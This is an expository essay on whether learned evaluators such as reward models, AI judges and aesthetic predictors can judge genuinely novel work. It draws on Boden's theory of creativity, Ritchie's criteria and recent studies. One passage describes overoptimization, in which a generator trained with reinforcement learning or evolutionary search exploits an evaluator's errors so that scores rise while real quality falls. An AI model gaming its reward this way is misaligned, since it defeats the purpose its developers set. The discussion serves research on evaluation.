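# Can learned evaluators judge the value of genuinely novel outputs?

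## Learned evaluators and the argument against trusting them on new work

A learned evaluator is a model trained to score outputs, such as stories, images, computer programs or plans for experiments. Developers use the scores to decide which of another system's outputs to keep, and often which kinds to produce more of. The worry about using such models to judge new work predates them. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden predicted that automating the evaluation of new ideas would be harder for AI than generating them. She defined a creative idea as novel, surprising and valuable, so a creative program must also identify which of its novel ideas are valuable.

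Boden's evidence came from the programs of the time. AM, which proposed mathematical concepts, had built-in rules of thumb for what was interesting, but it still produced far more useless items than powerful ideas, and its ratings were often wrong by human standards. AARON, a drawing program whose pictures hung in galleries, had no way to assess or improve its own work. Boden saw no obstacle in principle to doing better. But programmers would have to express the relevant values clearly enough to implement them, and people struggle to say what they like about a Bach fugue, let alone about a kind of music they have never heard.

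Learned evaluators at least partly remove the need to write values down, because the model infers a standard from examples of what people chose. The need for evaluation has also grown, since language models now generate research ideas at scale. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *IdeaReward* that the bottleneck has moved from producing candidate ideas to evaluating and selecting them before anyone runs the experiments. In mathematics and coding, a rule can often check the answer, but Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that most tasks have no such rule. For those tasks, developers have to build the score from data.

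### How a reward model gets its scores

A reward model takes an output and returns one number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that a person (or another AI) preferred. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method. Developers take a language model, attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a score, and adjust the model until preferred outputs tend to score higher than rejected ones.

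The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons long before language models existed. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose a reward model gives one short story a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that readers would choose the first story 73 times in 100. If the difference were 3, it would predict 95 times in 100. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reader's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the reader chose the first story and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Xin and colleagues trained their reward model for research ideas this way on 19,670 pairs.

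Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same prediction, since only the difference enters the formula. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt and that nobody should read the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. If a reward model gives both a sonnet and a grant proposal a 2, that doesn't mean they are equally good.

The formula also makes assumptions that real preferences often violate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them, including that preferences are never circular, that a single number captures them, and that it doesn't matter which annotator made the comparison. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns against treating the labels as ground truth, because annotators work under instructions and time pressure, reasonable annotators disagree, and some will reward a confident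 answer that is wrong.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to rate or compare outputs. It needs no preference data for the task at hand. Its standard comes from its earlier training and any criteria in the prompt. The model can grade a single output, say from 0 to 100 (pointwise judging), or pick the better of two (pairwise judging).

Learned judges tell answers apart much better when they compare them side by side than when they grade each one separately. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 both ways on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Separate grading produced ties in 59.8% of pairs, compared with 3.9% for side-by-side comparison. With each tie counted as half right, agreement with the reference labels rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell when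 an answer makes appropriate use of a user's history, found much the same. Separate grades from 1 to 5 put the better answer ahead in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, while direct comparison was right 89.0% of the time. Much of the apparent inability of separate grading to distinguish answers therefore comes from its coarse scale.

Pairwise judging also has drawbacks. Comparing every pair among 20 ideas takes 190 judgements, while scoring each idea separately takes 20. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026), a paper on automated research ideation, adds that a tournament ranks ideas but doesn't show whether an idea won on novelty or on feasibility. A judge may also favour whichever output comes first, so careful experimenters run each pair in both orders.

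The distinction between reward models and AI judges is not sharp. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge, having it compare two papers in words before choosing one. They trained it much like a reward model, on pairs of papers, to choose the one with more citations.

### What held-out accuracy measures

Because raw scores have no absolute meaning, developers usually test an evaluator on pairs of outputs held out from its training. Held-out accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the evaluator gives the preferred output the higher score. Xin and colleagues count a correct order as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a wrong order as 0, then take the average, so random guessing averages 50%. On their benchmark of research ideas, the best of 23 existing evaluators scored 62.8% on pairs ranked by peer review and 60.6% on pairs ranked by citations.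 Their reward model scored 67.8% and 72.4%, respectively.

Held-out pairs often come from the same source as the training pairs, in which case the accuracy only measures performance on similar material. The accuracy also depends on which comparisons the tester pools together. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept. Most of that agreement was about which prompts had good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27.

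That matters for best-of-n selection, where a system generates n outputs for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector gets 0.90, while a judge that gives all four the same score leaves a random pick, which gets about 0.74 on average, no matter how well the judge tells easy prompts from hard ones. In the experiment, the judge captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick.

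### What people do with the scores

Besides best-of-n selection, an evaluator's scores can be used to rank finished outputs, so that a person reads the most promising first, or to discard outputs that fall below a threshold. Neither use changes the generator, and each mistake misplaces or discards one output.

Reinforcement learning goes further, since the score changes the generator. Tong and colleagues had a model propose a group of follow-up ideas to a published paper. Their judge compared each idea with all the others, an idea's share of wins became its reward, and training made ideas like the winners more likely. Evolutionary search uses a similar loop without necessarily retraining anything. It keeps the high scorers, varies or recombines them, scores the offspring, and repeats. In some of the evolutionary art programs that Boden describes, a person made the selection in every round.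 A learned evaluator can make far more selections than anyone has time for, but then no person looks at the intermediate results, and each round builds on the errors of earlier ones.

### The argument

The case against trusting learned evaluators with new work has four premises:

1. Genuinely novel outputs lie outside the evaluator's training distribution, meaning the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind occurs.
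2. The evaluator's scores are unreliable there.
3. Some of the value of novel work escapes existing standards.
4. Optimization seeks out the evaluator's errors.

The conclusion is that a learned evaluator cannot by itself guide a search for new and valuable things.

Whether Premise 1 is true depends largely on what counts as similar work, since a poem can be unlike every other poem in its imagery but ordinary in its grammar and length. The premise can look true by definition because a work would not be new if the training data had held plenty of work like it.

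The reasoning behind premise 2 is that comparisons determine the scores only near the cases that people compared. If the preferred answer in every training pair was both more accurate and longer, a function that scores accuracy and a function that scores length would fit the data equally well, but they would score a short, accurate answer differently. Zhao gives the example of a medical question where a rater prefers a cautious answer to a brief one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label does not indicate how much caution counted, or how the same rater would choose between two longer answers.

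Premise 3 would hold even if the evaluator reproduced today's expert opinion perfectly. Boden held that when someone changes the rules of a style instead of working within them, the results need to be evaluated in at least partly different ways. She also noted that Bach, Mozart and Donne were all neglected or criticized at times. An evaluator that had perfectly learned the taste of such a period would also have rated their work poorly.

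As for premise 4, suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 drafts almost perfectly but wildly overrates one bad draft. Someone who keeps the top scorer will choose that draft every time, whereas someone who picks at random will choose it only once in a thousand tries. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search repeat the selection over many rounds, which can cause overoptimization, where the score keeps rising after a more trusted measure of quality has begun to fall. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the generator close to its starting point. Zhao observes that without it, training can collapse onto a narrow set of outputs that the reward model overrates. The penalty is awkward for anyone looking for novelty, because it discourages every step away from what the generator already tends to produce.

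The premises depend on one another to different degrees. If scores stay accurate on unfamiliar work, optimization has few errors to exploit, and the argument depends on premise 3 alone. If existing standards do cover the value of new work, the remaining problem is accuracy, which better data might fix. The argument also fails to distinguish three abilities that an evaluator could have separately: recognizing that an output is new, recognizing that it is good, and staying accurate while a search optimizes for high scores. Because the argument is limited to what an evaluator can do "by itself", a proof checker, an experiment or a human reader could still catch what the evaluator misses.

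### The opposing hope

People who build learned evaluators hope that the evaluators learn criteria that carry over to cases they have never seen. A mathematician can find the gap in a proof whose central idea is new to her, because what makes a step valid has not changed. If a model learns standards like these from its examples, it can fairly score an output that is far from all of them. Nobody has to be able to state the standards. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) argues that tacit standards of scholarly quality get lost when people try to turn them into instructions, but that the record of what a field published, and in how prestigious a venue, preserves enough of them to train an evaluator where no checkable answer exists.

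Tong and colleagues offer some of the most direct evidence that learned evaluators can judge new work. They trained their judge on citations, using 720,341 pairs of papers from 2024 or earlier matched by field and date, and counted a choice as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both presentation orders. On papers from 2025, training raised the accuracy of their larger Qwen3 model from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, and in mathematics, from 79.9% to 83.3%. The citation-trained judge also got better at predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores, going from 76.8% to 88.5%. A judge that had only memorized which topics were popular in one field would probably not make all of these gains.

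Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss a paper whose influence comes late. They also acknowledge that when they used a smaller version of their judge, SciJudge, to train a model that proposes ideas, other language models decided whether the ideas had improved, and nobody carried the ideas out. The transfer also looks weaker on other test material. Xin and colleagues included SciJudge among their 23 evaluators, and it scored 60.6% on citation pairs and 51.6% on peer-review pairs. Their pairs may be harder, because the citation pairs match papers closely by topic and the judge sees a structured summary of the idea instead of the title and abstract. Most papers in any year also apply methods already familiar from the previous year's papers, so a 2025 test paper can be new to a judge trained on earlier papers without using new methods.

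## What makes an output genuinely novel, and novel to whom

According to Premise 1, genuinely novel outputs lie outside the evaluator's training distribution. Whether that is true depends on what "novel" means and whose experience sets the baseline. Boden called an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person or program that produced it, even if others have had it before, and H-creative (H for historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. An H-creative idea is also P-creative for whoever thought of it first, but many P-creative ideas are not H-creative.

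An output can be new to the system that produces it even if people have known it for centuries. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes BACON, a family of programs that searched experimental data for mathematical relationships, trying the simplest ones first. Using measurements from the notebooks of long-dead scientists, the programs arrived at Ohm's law, Boyle's law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion, all of which any physicist would have recognized.

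### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also sorted new ideas by how they come about. Combinational novelty joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Her example is Jape, a program that makes punning riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Jape has templates for nine types of joke. Its network of more than 30,000 units records the sound, spelling, meaning and grammar of words, and its rules search the network for words that fit a template. In this riddle, the word must sound like "serial" and relate to fibre.

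Jape's developer, Binsted, tested its riddles on children, who had never heard them. The children could reliably tell the riddles from random combinations of words. They generally found jokes from published joke books funnier, but the difference disappeared when Binsted excluded riddles from Jape's weakest templates. The children could evidently judge new riddles using whatever they had learned about jokes from old ones.

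Exploratory novelty comes from searching a conceptual space, the set of outputs that the accepted rules of a style or field allow. For example, architects have written a grammar for Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie houses, a set of rules for building up a design step by step. The grammar generates every Prairie house that Wright designed as well as new ones, which people who know the style accept as Prairie houses. Many later design decisions depend on where the fireplace goes but none depend on adding a balcony, so an unusual fireplace can produce a much more surprising house than an unusual balcony can.

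Transformational novelty requires a change to the rules themselves. One rule of Euclid's geometry, the parallel postulate, is that exactly one line through a point not on a given line runs parallel to that line. The angles of a triangle add up to 180° because of this rule. If we draw a line through the triangle's top corner, parallel to the base, the postulate guarantees that the two base angles reappear on either side of the top angle, and the three together make a straight line.

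*Précis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) distinguishes improbable ideas from ideas that were impossible until someone changed the conceptual space. Spherical geometry illustrates the second kind. On a sphere, the straightest possible lines are circles like the equator, and any two of them meet, so there are no parallels. A book excerpt in Gizmodo introduces this geometry with a walk from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole. The path forms a triangle with three right angles, 270° in all, which nobody could have found by searching harder under Euclid's rules.

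People do not always welcome novel ideas. The mathematician Saccheri worked out what would follow if the parallel postulate were false, and called the results "repugnant" because he had found no contradiction. According to Intellectual Mathematics' *Repugnant to the nature of a straight line*, mathematicians took another hundred years to accept that this geometry was consistent.

Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is not clear-cut. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that the old rules excluded, and even an amateur painter slightly changes the style that a teacher passed on. She suggests counting superficial tweaks as exploration, so someone must judge in each case whether a tweak is superficial.

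### Wiggins's universe, rules and routes

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to make Boden's scheme precise. He starts with a universe U that contains every possible concept, including half-finished ones. A set of rules R picks out the members of U that belong to the style or field, which gives the conceptual space C:

C = ⟦R⟧(U),

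where the double brackets mean "apply these rules as a test". If U is every possible piece of music and R is the rules of Bach's chorale harmony, C is every possible Bach-style chorale.

A second set of rules, T, describes how a particular creator searches for concepts. It takes the concepts the creator already has and produces the next ones to consider. (A third set, E, specifies which concepts are valued.) Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonize a melody in Bach's style at first sight, with a student struggling through the same exercise. The two share R but differ in T. A creator's T may never reach some parts of C, and it may also lead outside C.

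Separating R from T exposes a problem with Boden's distinction between exploration and transformation. Suppose a composer finds a chorale in a part of C so hard to reach that nobody else has got there. She has changed no rules, so this is exploration. A second composer changes R, but the new space is just the old one plus a single piece. This is transformation, but it may well matter less than the first composer's discovery. A third composer cannot reach a certain chorale with her present technique, so she changes the technique. She can now write something she could not write before, but R stays the same, so she has not transformed anything in Boden's sense. Wiggins points out that an outsider often could not tell these events apart, and he concludes that the boundary is ill-defined.

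His remedy is to distinguish two kinds of transformation. An R-transformation changes what counts as a member of the field, and the field itself changes if other people adopt it. A T-transformation changes only one creator's technique. The distinction matters for learned evaluators because they usually score an output without seeing how the generator produced it. A generator can overhaul its whole method and still produce an ordinary chorale, which would be familiar to any evaluator trained on Bach.

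Wiggins also argues that transformation is a kind of exploration, one level up. Rules are strings of symbols in some language, so a creator can search all the possible rule sets. In geometry, the search might move from "exactly one parallel" to "no parallels" and "at least two parallels". At a minimum, a new rule set is worth having if it lets the creator reach a valued concept that was out of reach before. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) describes a practical version, in which a language model changes the assumptions behind a problem, leaves its fixed requirements alone, and looks for solutions under the new assumptions. The method keeps only the changes that open a meaningfully different set of solutions without making the task easier.

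Boden replied that exploration and transformation remain distinct, because exploration keeps all the initial rules of a space and transformation changes some of them. The two positions seem compatible, since they hold different things fixed. But on Wiggins's view, whether an output comes from a different space may depend on what the evaluator was trained on. For a model trained only on Euclidean proofs, a proof about triangles on a sphere comes from a different space. If the model was trained on proofs from many geometries, it has examples of how the axioms can vary, and one more geometry may be just another point in a familiar space.

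### How much changes when a rule changes

One way to measure how deep a change goes is to count what depends on the thing changed. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) does this by representing a scientific field as a graph with no loops. Each node is a constraint, with arrows to the constraints it depends on. Axioms are the nodes that depend on nothing. A node's transformative potential is the number of other nodes that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

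In a three-node fragment of geometry, the rule that every angle of an equilateral triangle is 60° depends on the rule that a triangle's angles sum to 180°, which depends on the parallel postulate. Their potentials, which count the rules that depend on each one directly or indirectly, are 0, 1 and 2. Schapiro, Black and Varshney prove that the highest potential in any such graph always belongs to an axiom. If it belonged to a rule that wasn't an axiom, that rule would depend on another, which would have all the same dependents plus the rule itself. The other rule would then have a higher potential, which is a contradiction.

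The theorem follows almost immediately from the definition, and it is easy to read too much into it. An axiom with few dependents can have less potential than a rule with many. The number of dependents also varies with how someone chose to write the field down. For example, given the usual other axioms, mathematicians can assume that a triangle's angles sum to 180° and derive the parallel postulate from that, which reverses the direction of dependence. Schapiro, Black and Varshney say that their theory may suit formal subjects best.

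Still, the graph shows that a transformation leaves part of a field unchanged. The proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles doesn't use the parallel postulate, so it still holds in geometries where the postulate is false. In a paper on such a geometry, one assumption and its consequences could be new to an evaluator, while the logic, the notation and many of the lemmas are very familiar.

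### Measuring novelty from the evaluator's side

Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, define a work as novel to a learner if the learner has not experienced it, so the same work can be novel to one learner and not to another. They separately define a *transformative* work as one that changes the learner's hypothesis about what belongs to the field, and prove that neither property implies the other. A learner can keep the same hypothesis after experiencing any number of novel works, and a learner that keeps track of its confidence can change its hypothesis after hearing a familiar song again.

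Premise 1 is false under that definition of novelty. Nearly all the held-out pairs that developers use to test an evaluator are novel in this sense, yet they often fall well within the training distribution, because a pair can be absent from the training data and still closely resemble it.

A definition that could support the premise needs some measure of distance. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, count a situation as novel if its difference from even the closest past experience exceeds a threshold:

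min D(past, new) > δ.

The measure of difference D and the threshold δ both depend on the task. In one experiment, a program had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. It did just as well when the researchers changed the strength of gravity, although its internal model still used the old value. An unexpected sideways force made it perform worse.

Boult and colleagues also distinguish novelty in the world from novelty in the part of it that a system can observe, and they call novelty that the system cannot observe imperceptible. Xin and colleagues' reward model scores structured summaries of research ideas, so any originality that lies in a detail the summary omits is imperceptible to the model.

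If novelty is measured only by distance from other pictures, random static counts as more novel than any painting. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much an observer learns. The observer is an image model, and the reward is how much its error on a new image falls after a little training. The reward is small for a cliché because the error starts low, and small for static because there is no pattern to learn. It depends on the observer as well as the image, so the same image can get a large reward with one model and none with another.

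### Where history, generator and evaluator disagree

An output can be new to the world, to the system that generated it, or to the model that scores it. An output that is new to the world is also new to its generator, but it may closely resemble the evaluator's training data. An output can also be new to the generator or the evaluator even though people came up with it long ago.

An output can be new to history even when the evaluator has learned about all of its parts. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish et al., 2026) asked language models to connect unrelated things and invent something from the connection. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 linked them as things whose coverings host small creatures, barnacles on the whale and dust mites on the mattress. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so the model proposed a drone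 that removes barnacles from whales. Quite possibly nobody had suggested this before, but an evaluator trained on ordinary text would have learned about whales, barnacles, drones and cleaning.

Some evidence suggests that a model can often recognize a new combination of objects if each object appeared in its training data. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on photos whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. Given a caption, CLIP ranked the right photo in its top ten about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. It did slightly worse when matching photos to captions.

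How often each object appeared separately in CLIP's training data predicted how well CLIP recognized new combinations of objects. Wiedemer and colleagues averaged the counts with a geometric mean, which a rare object pulls down sharply, so the least familiar part of a new combination limits performance most. If one object appeared 10,000 times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean is 1,000, whereas the ordinary average is 5,050.

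These were photos of everyday scenes, new to CLIP but not to the world. That is the right test for premise 1, which concerns the evaluator's data. But the test covered only physical objects, and it measured recognition. A model could understand what a whale-grooming drone is without being able to judge whether it is worth building.

Combining two things can also produce a third with properties that neither had, as when "organism" and "machine" give "cyborg". Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues call this blending and distinguish it from analogy. They argue that blending has the least in common with recombining known parts, and the 35 models they tested were 10 to 16 percentage points worse at it than at associations and analogies. The models were tested on producing blends, so the result only weakly suggests that judging them might be harder too.

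An output can be new to the system that generated it but already in the literature. BACON's laws are an old example. Scientific American reports a recent one, in which a researcher named Ananth used an AI system to look for a scheme with a stronger form of security. Just before the work was due to go online, Ananth remembered seeing the system's first construction somewhere. Another group had published essentially the same one earlier that year. If the AI system had not encountered that paper, the construction was new to it, but it would not have been new to an evaluator that had. The proof that the construction met the stronger standard was new to everyone, so the output contained both old and new work.

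In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature, so they were new only to the people who judged them.

A learned evaluator can have the same mismatch with a whole artistic tradition. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores how attractive an image is, and developers have used it to choose training images for generators such as Stable Diffusion. Researchers commonly count an image as high-quality if it scores at least 6.5. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Of the 2,289 images from the European paintings department, 35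 reached 6.5. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman, 13,269 Egyptian or 13,054 Islamic images did. Taylor and colleagues found that the ratings used to train the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. These people probably rated few objects such as Greek vases.

Missing data may not be the whole explanation. Taylor and colleagues note that the predictor may give higher scores to flat, figurative pictures. Their figures give this some support. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts scored 6.5 or higher. The median for that group was 4.72, almost identical to the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The Greek and Roman median was lower still, at 4.29.

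The predictor also shows that "training distribution" can mean two things for one evaluator. It takes its description of each image from CLIP, which was trained on a huge number of captioned web images, almost certainly including Greek vases. The predictor was then trained on ratings of far fewer images. Reward models are also trained in two stages, first on the underlying language model's large body of text and then on a comparatively small set of preferences. A style can be well represented in the first dataset and almost absent from the second, in which case the evaluator can recognize the work but has few examples of how people judged similar work.

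### What premise 1 covers

The premise starts to apply when an output has a rare part, when a combination has properties its parts lack, or when an output falls in an area of a style with few rated examples. It mostly doesn't apply to new combinations of familiar parts, at least when the whole follows from the parts, or to new outputs in a well-covered style, such as another Prairie house.

It applies most clearly to transformations. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) distinguishes looking between known examples, looking beyond them, and "hyperpolation", which goes outside the dimensions along which the examples vary, and argues that transformational creativity requires hyperpolation. An evaluator's examples can hardly cover a dimension along which they don't vary. CLIP is a rough parallel. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*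 (2025) notes from earlier work that CLIP fails to generalize when researchers remove every non-natural image from its training data, although it copes well with new pairs of familiar objects.

Even a change that transforms a field is novel to an evaluator only if it is missing from the evaluator's training data. Non-Euclidean geometry transformed mathematics, but it appears often in today's textbooks, so it isn't novel to a model trained on them. Conversely, a Greek vase can differ more from an aesthetic predictor's rated examples than a picture someone generated this morning does.

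Premise 1 is therefore a serious problem for using a learned evaluator to recognize the next non-Euclidean geometry, but much less of a problem for everyday creative work. Boden estimates that exploration makes up the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do, including work that is new to history, and that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring spaces he had already opened up.

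## What value means and how creativity researchers rate it

Boden's definition of a creative idea requires value as well as novelty, but "value" can mean several things. *Using online networks to analyse the value of electronic music* (Jordanous, Allington and Dueck, 2014) lists correctness, worthiness, quality and usefulness. When judging an evaluator, it helps to separate four kinds of value: whether an output is correct, whether it is useful, whether an audience finds it beautiful or interesting, and whether it leads to something better later.

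A proof is correct regardless of who reads it, but usefulness depends on the user. In their survey *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018) discuss a terrorist who devises a new and effective kind of attack, which is useful to the terrorist and terrible for everyone else. Beauty and interest depend on the audience. An output's worth as a stepping stone depends on what other people, or a search program, later do with it, so nobody can observe that worth when the output first appears.

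An output can have one kind of value without the others. Saccheri's theorems were correct, but he found them repugnant, and much of their value turned out to be as a step towards non-Euclidean geometry. Engineers tend to rank the kinds of value. In Cropley and Cropley's scheme, as Lamb and colleagues describe it, a product must first solve its intended problem. Only then does it matter whether it is new, then whether it is elegant, and then whether the solution applies to other problems. It is unclear whether any such order applies to poems or paintings.

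### Creativity without value

In *Improbable Creativity*, Dorin and Korb (2009) define creativity without reference to value. They use "framework" to mean a partly random procedure for generating things, such as a style of painting. On their definition, creativity is introducing and using a framework that is fairly likely to produce patterns that earlier frameworks were unlikely to produce. If a certain kind of picture would turn up once in a million works under an old style and once in a hundred under a new one, the new style makes it 10,000 times more likely. Their examples include perspective drawing in the Renaissance and the introduction of negative numbers.

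Dorin and Korb drop value from their definition of creativity because it depends on how people receive a work after it is made. Critics and historians long undervalued women's contributions to art and science, and Dorin and Korb think it would be perverse to conclude that those women were less creative than men. Van Gogh and Copernicus won recognition only later, so whatever made their work creative must have been present while they were working.

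The psychologist Csikszentmihalyi accepts that an artist's creativity can change after the artist has died, a conclusion that Dorin and Korb find perverse. Lamb and colleagues explain that this follows from his view that creativity lies in the interaction between a person and the surrounding culture. They want to keep value as a criterion for creativity in most cases, because people judge human art and science by their value and should hold computers to the same standard.

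This is partly a dispute about a word. Dorin and Korb don't object to combining the two ideas as "valued creativity", and a developer choosing ten drafts out of a thousand needs to judge value whatever it is called. But their argument is a good reason to judge novelty and value separately. It also matters for testing, because an evaluator that had learned the old prejudice against women's paintings would look accurate on held-out examples from the same period.

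### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, proposed assessing a program from its outputs alone. The assessor first identifies the inspiring set, the existing works that influenced the program's design. Each output then gets two ratings between 0 and 1, one for typicality and one for value. Typicality is how far the output is an example of the intended kind of thing, and value is how good it is. Binsted's tests of Jape fit this scheme, since the children judged whether each item was a joke and how funny it was.

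Ritchie counts an output as novel in one sense if it is missing from the inspiring set, and in another if its typicality is low, so he has no separate rating for novelty. He insists on typicality because computers can easily produce the wrong kind of thing. For example, a program that produced only random strings of letters would produce something unlike any existing poem, but it would not be writing poetry.

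From these ingredients Ritchie builds 18 criteria, most of them averages or ratios. Criterion 7 is the share of untypical outputs that are valued:

(number of outputs that are both untypical and valued) / (number of untypical outputs).

Suppose a program writes ten poems and readers rate them as follows.

| Poem | Typicality | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
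| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A poem counts as untypical if its typicality is 0.5 or less, and as valued if its value is at least 0.6. Poems 7 to 10 are untypical, and readers valued two of them (7 and 9), so criterion 7 comes to 2/4, or 0.5. Readers valued three of the six typical poems, which is also 0.5. By these ratings, the program does as well with untypical poems as with typical ones.

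The result depends heavily on the thresholds. If a poem needs a rating of 0.7 to count as valued, criterion 7 drops to 0.25. The same happens with real programs. Ritchie reviews a study by Gervás of WASP, a program that writes Spanish verse. Volunteers rated 168 of its outputs. With the typicality and value thresholds both at 0.7, 12% of the untypical verses counted as valued. Lowering the value threshold to 0.3 raised that to 45%, and setting both thresholds to 0.5 reduced it to zero.

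Errors in the value column are a worse problem. Suppose the readers had marked every untypical poem 0.3 too low. Poems 7 and 9 would get 0.5 and 0.3, and criterion 7 would fall from 0.5 to 0, even though the poems were the same and all the ratings of typical poems were right. The criterion is only as reliable as the value ratings for untypical outputs, which are the ratings that premise 2 calls into question. Ritchie expects human judges to supply these ratings in most cases, but says he has "no firm proposals" on what a rating should be based on.

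Some researchers have tried to compute the value ratings instead. Divago, a program that blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird", searches for blends that meet a goal. Its developers also rated each blend's value by how well it met that goal. When Divago invented creatures, their average value was 1.0, the maximum, which shows that the search worked but not that anyone would want the creatures.

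Using typicality as the measure of value fails in a different way. In *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, Ventura imagines a program that generates random black-and-white images until one nearly matches a picture from the web. He uses an image's recognizability as the measure of both its typicality and its value. As the required match approaches exactness, the program passes every Ritchie criterion that still applies meaningfully, although Ventura thinks it is plainly not creative. Criterion 7, which looks for outputs with low typicality and high value, is always zero because the same score can't be both low and high. A learned evaluator whose scores tracked only typicality would likewise never rate an untypical output as valuable.

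### Two ways of getting ratings

The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the Consensual Assessment Technique in 1983. People with similar experience each make something, such as a collage, and experts in that field then rate how creative each piece is. The experts work alone, without a definition of creativity or a list of criteria, and must use the whole scale. The assessment succeeds only if most of the experts agree in their ratings. The technique relies on standards that the experts may be unable to state, as does training an evaluator on expert choices.

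Lamb and colleagues report that expert panels usually agree well. Novices agree much less with one another, and their ratings tend not to correlate with the experts' ratings. In one of Lamb's studies, the two groups' ratings were negatively correlated. Lamb and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use experts whenever possible and never to pool the two groups.

Experts can agree and still be wrong, though, because those who trained in the same tradition can share its mistakes. A panel of Bach's contemporaries, for example, might have agreed closely and still misjudged his work. A researcher interviewed in Contagious' *We already knew there's a bias against creativity* also says that people's opinions of ideas' usefulness varied more as the ideas became more novel. If this holds generally, a researcher who throws out ratings whenever the panel disagrees will throw out more of the ratings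 for novel work.

Anna Jordanous developed SPECS, the Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems. She studied how people define creativity and identified 14 components, including originality, value, competence in the domain, and independence. In her case study, musicians learned how several music-improvising programs worked, listened to examples, and rated each program on all 14. Jordanous keeps the ratings separate, so a developer might learn that a program is competent but shows little independence, which a single score would hide.

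Value is one of the 14 components in SPECS, so the procedure helps organize value ratings, but someone still has to supply them. Many of the other components are impossible to rate without knowing how the program works, and a learned evaluator usually receives only the finished output. There is also little evidence that the procedure is accurate. Lamb and colleagues know of only one set of creativity criteria that researchers have tested for validity the way psychologists test theirs, and it applies to tools that help people be creative.

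Different ways of asking experts can also produce different answers. Jordanous compared how often researchers cited various creative systems with experts' opinions of them. The citation counts roughly matched expert ratings on structured criteria such as Ritchie's, but not the answers of experts she simply asked how creative each system was. This matters for evaluators such as SciJudge, which learned from citations.

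### Whose judgement is the yardstick

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had expert and lay readers judge the same prose. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from creative-writing master's programs in the United States, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Three language models from 2024 got the same instructions and sample excerpts. The writers then served as the expert judges, though never of their own work, and 131 college-educated people served as the lay judges. Without being told which was which, three experts and five lay readers compared each human passage with an AI one, and the majority in each group decided the result.

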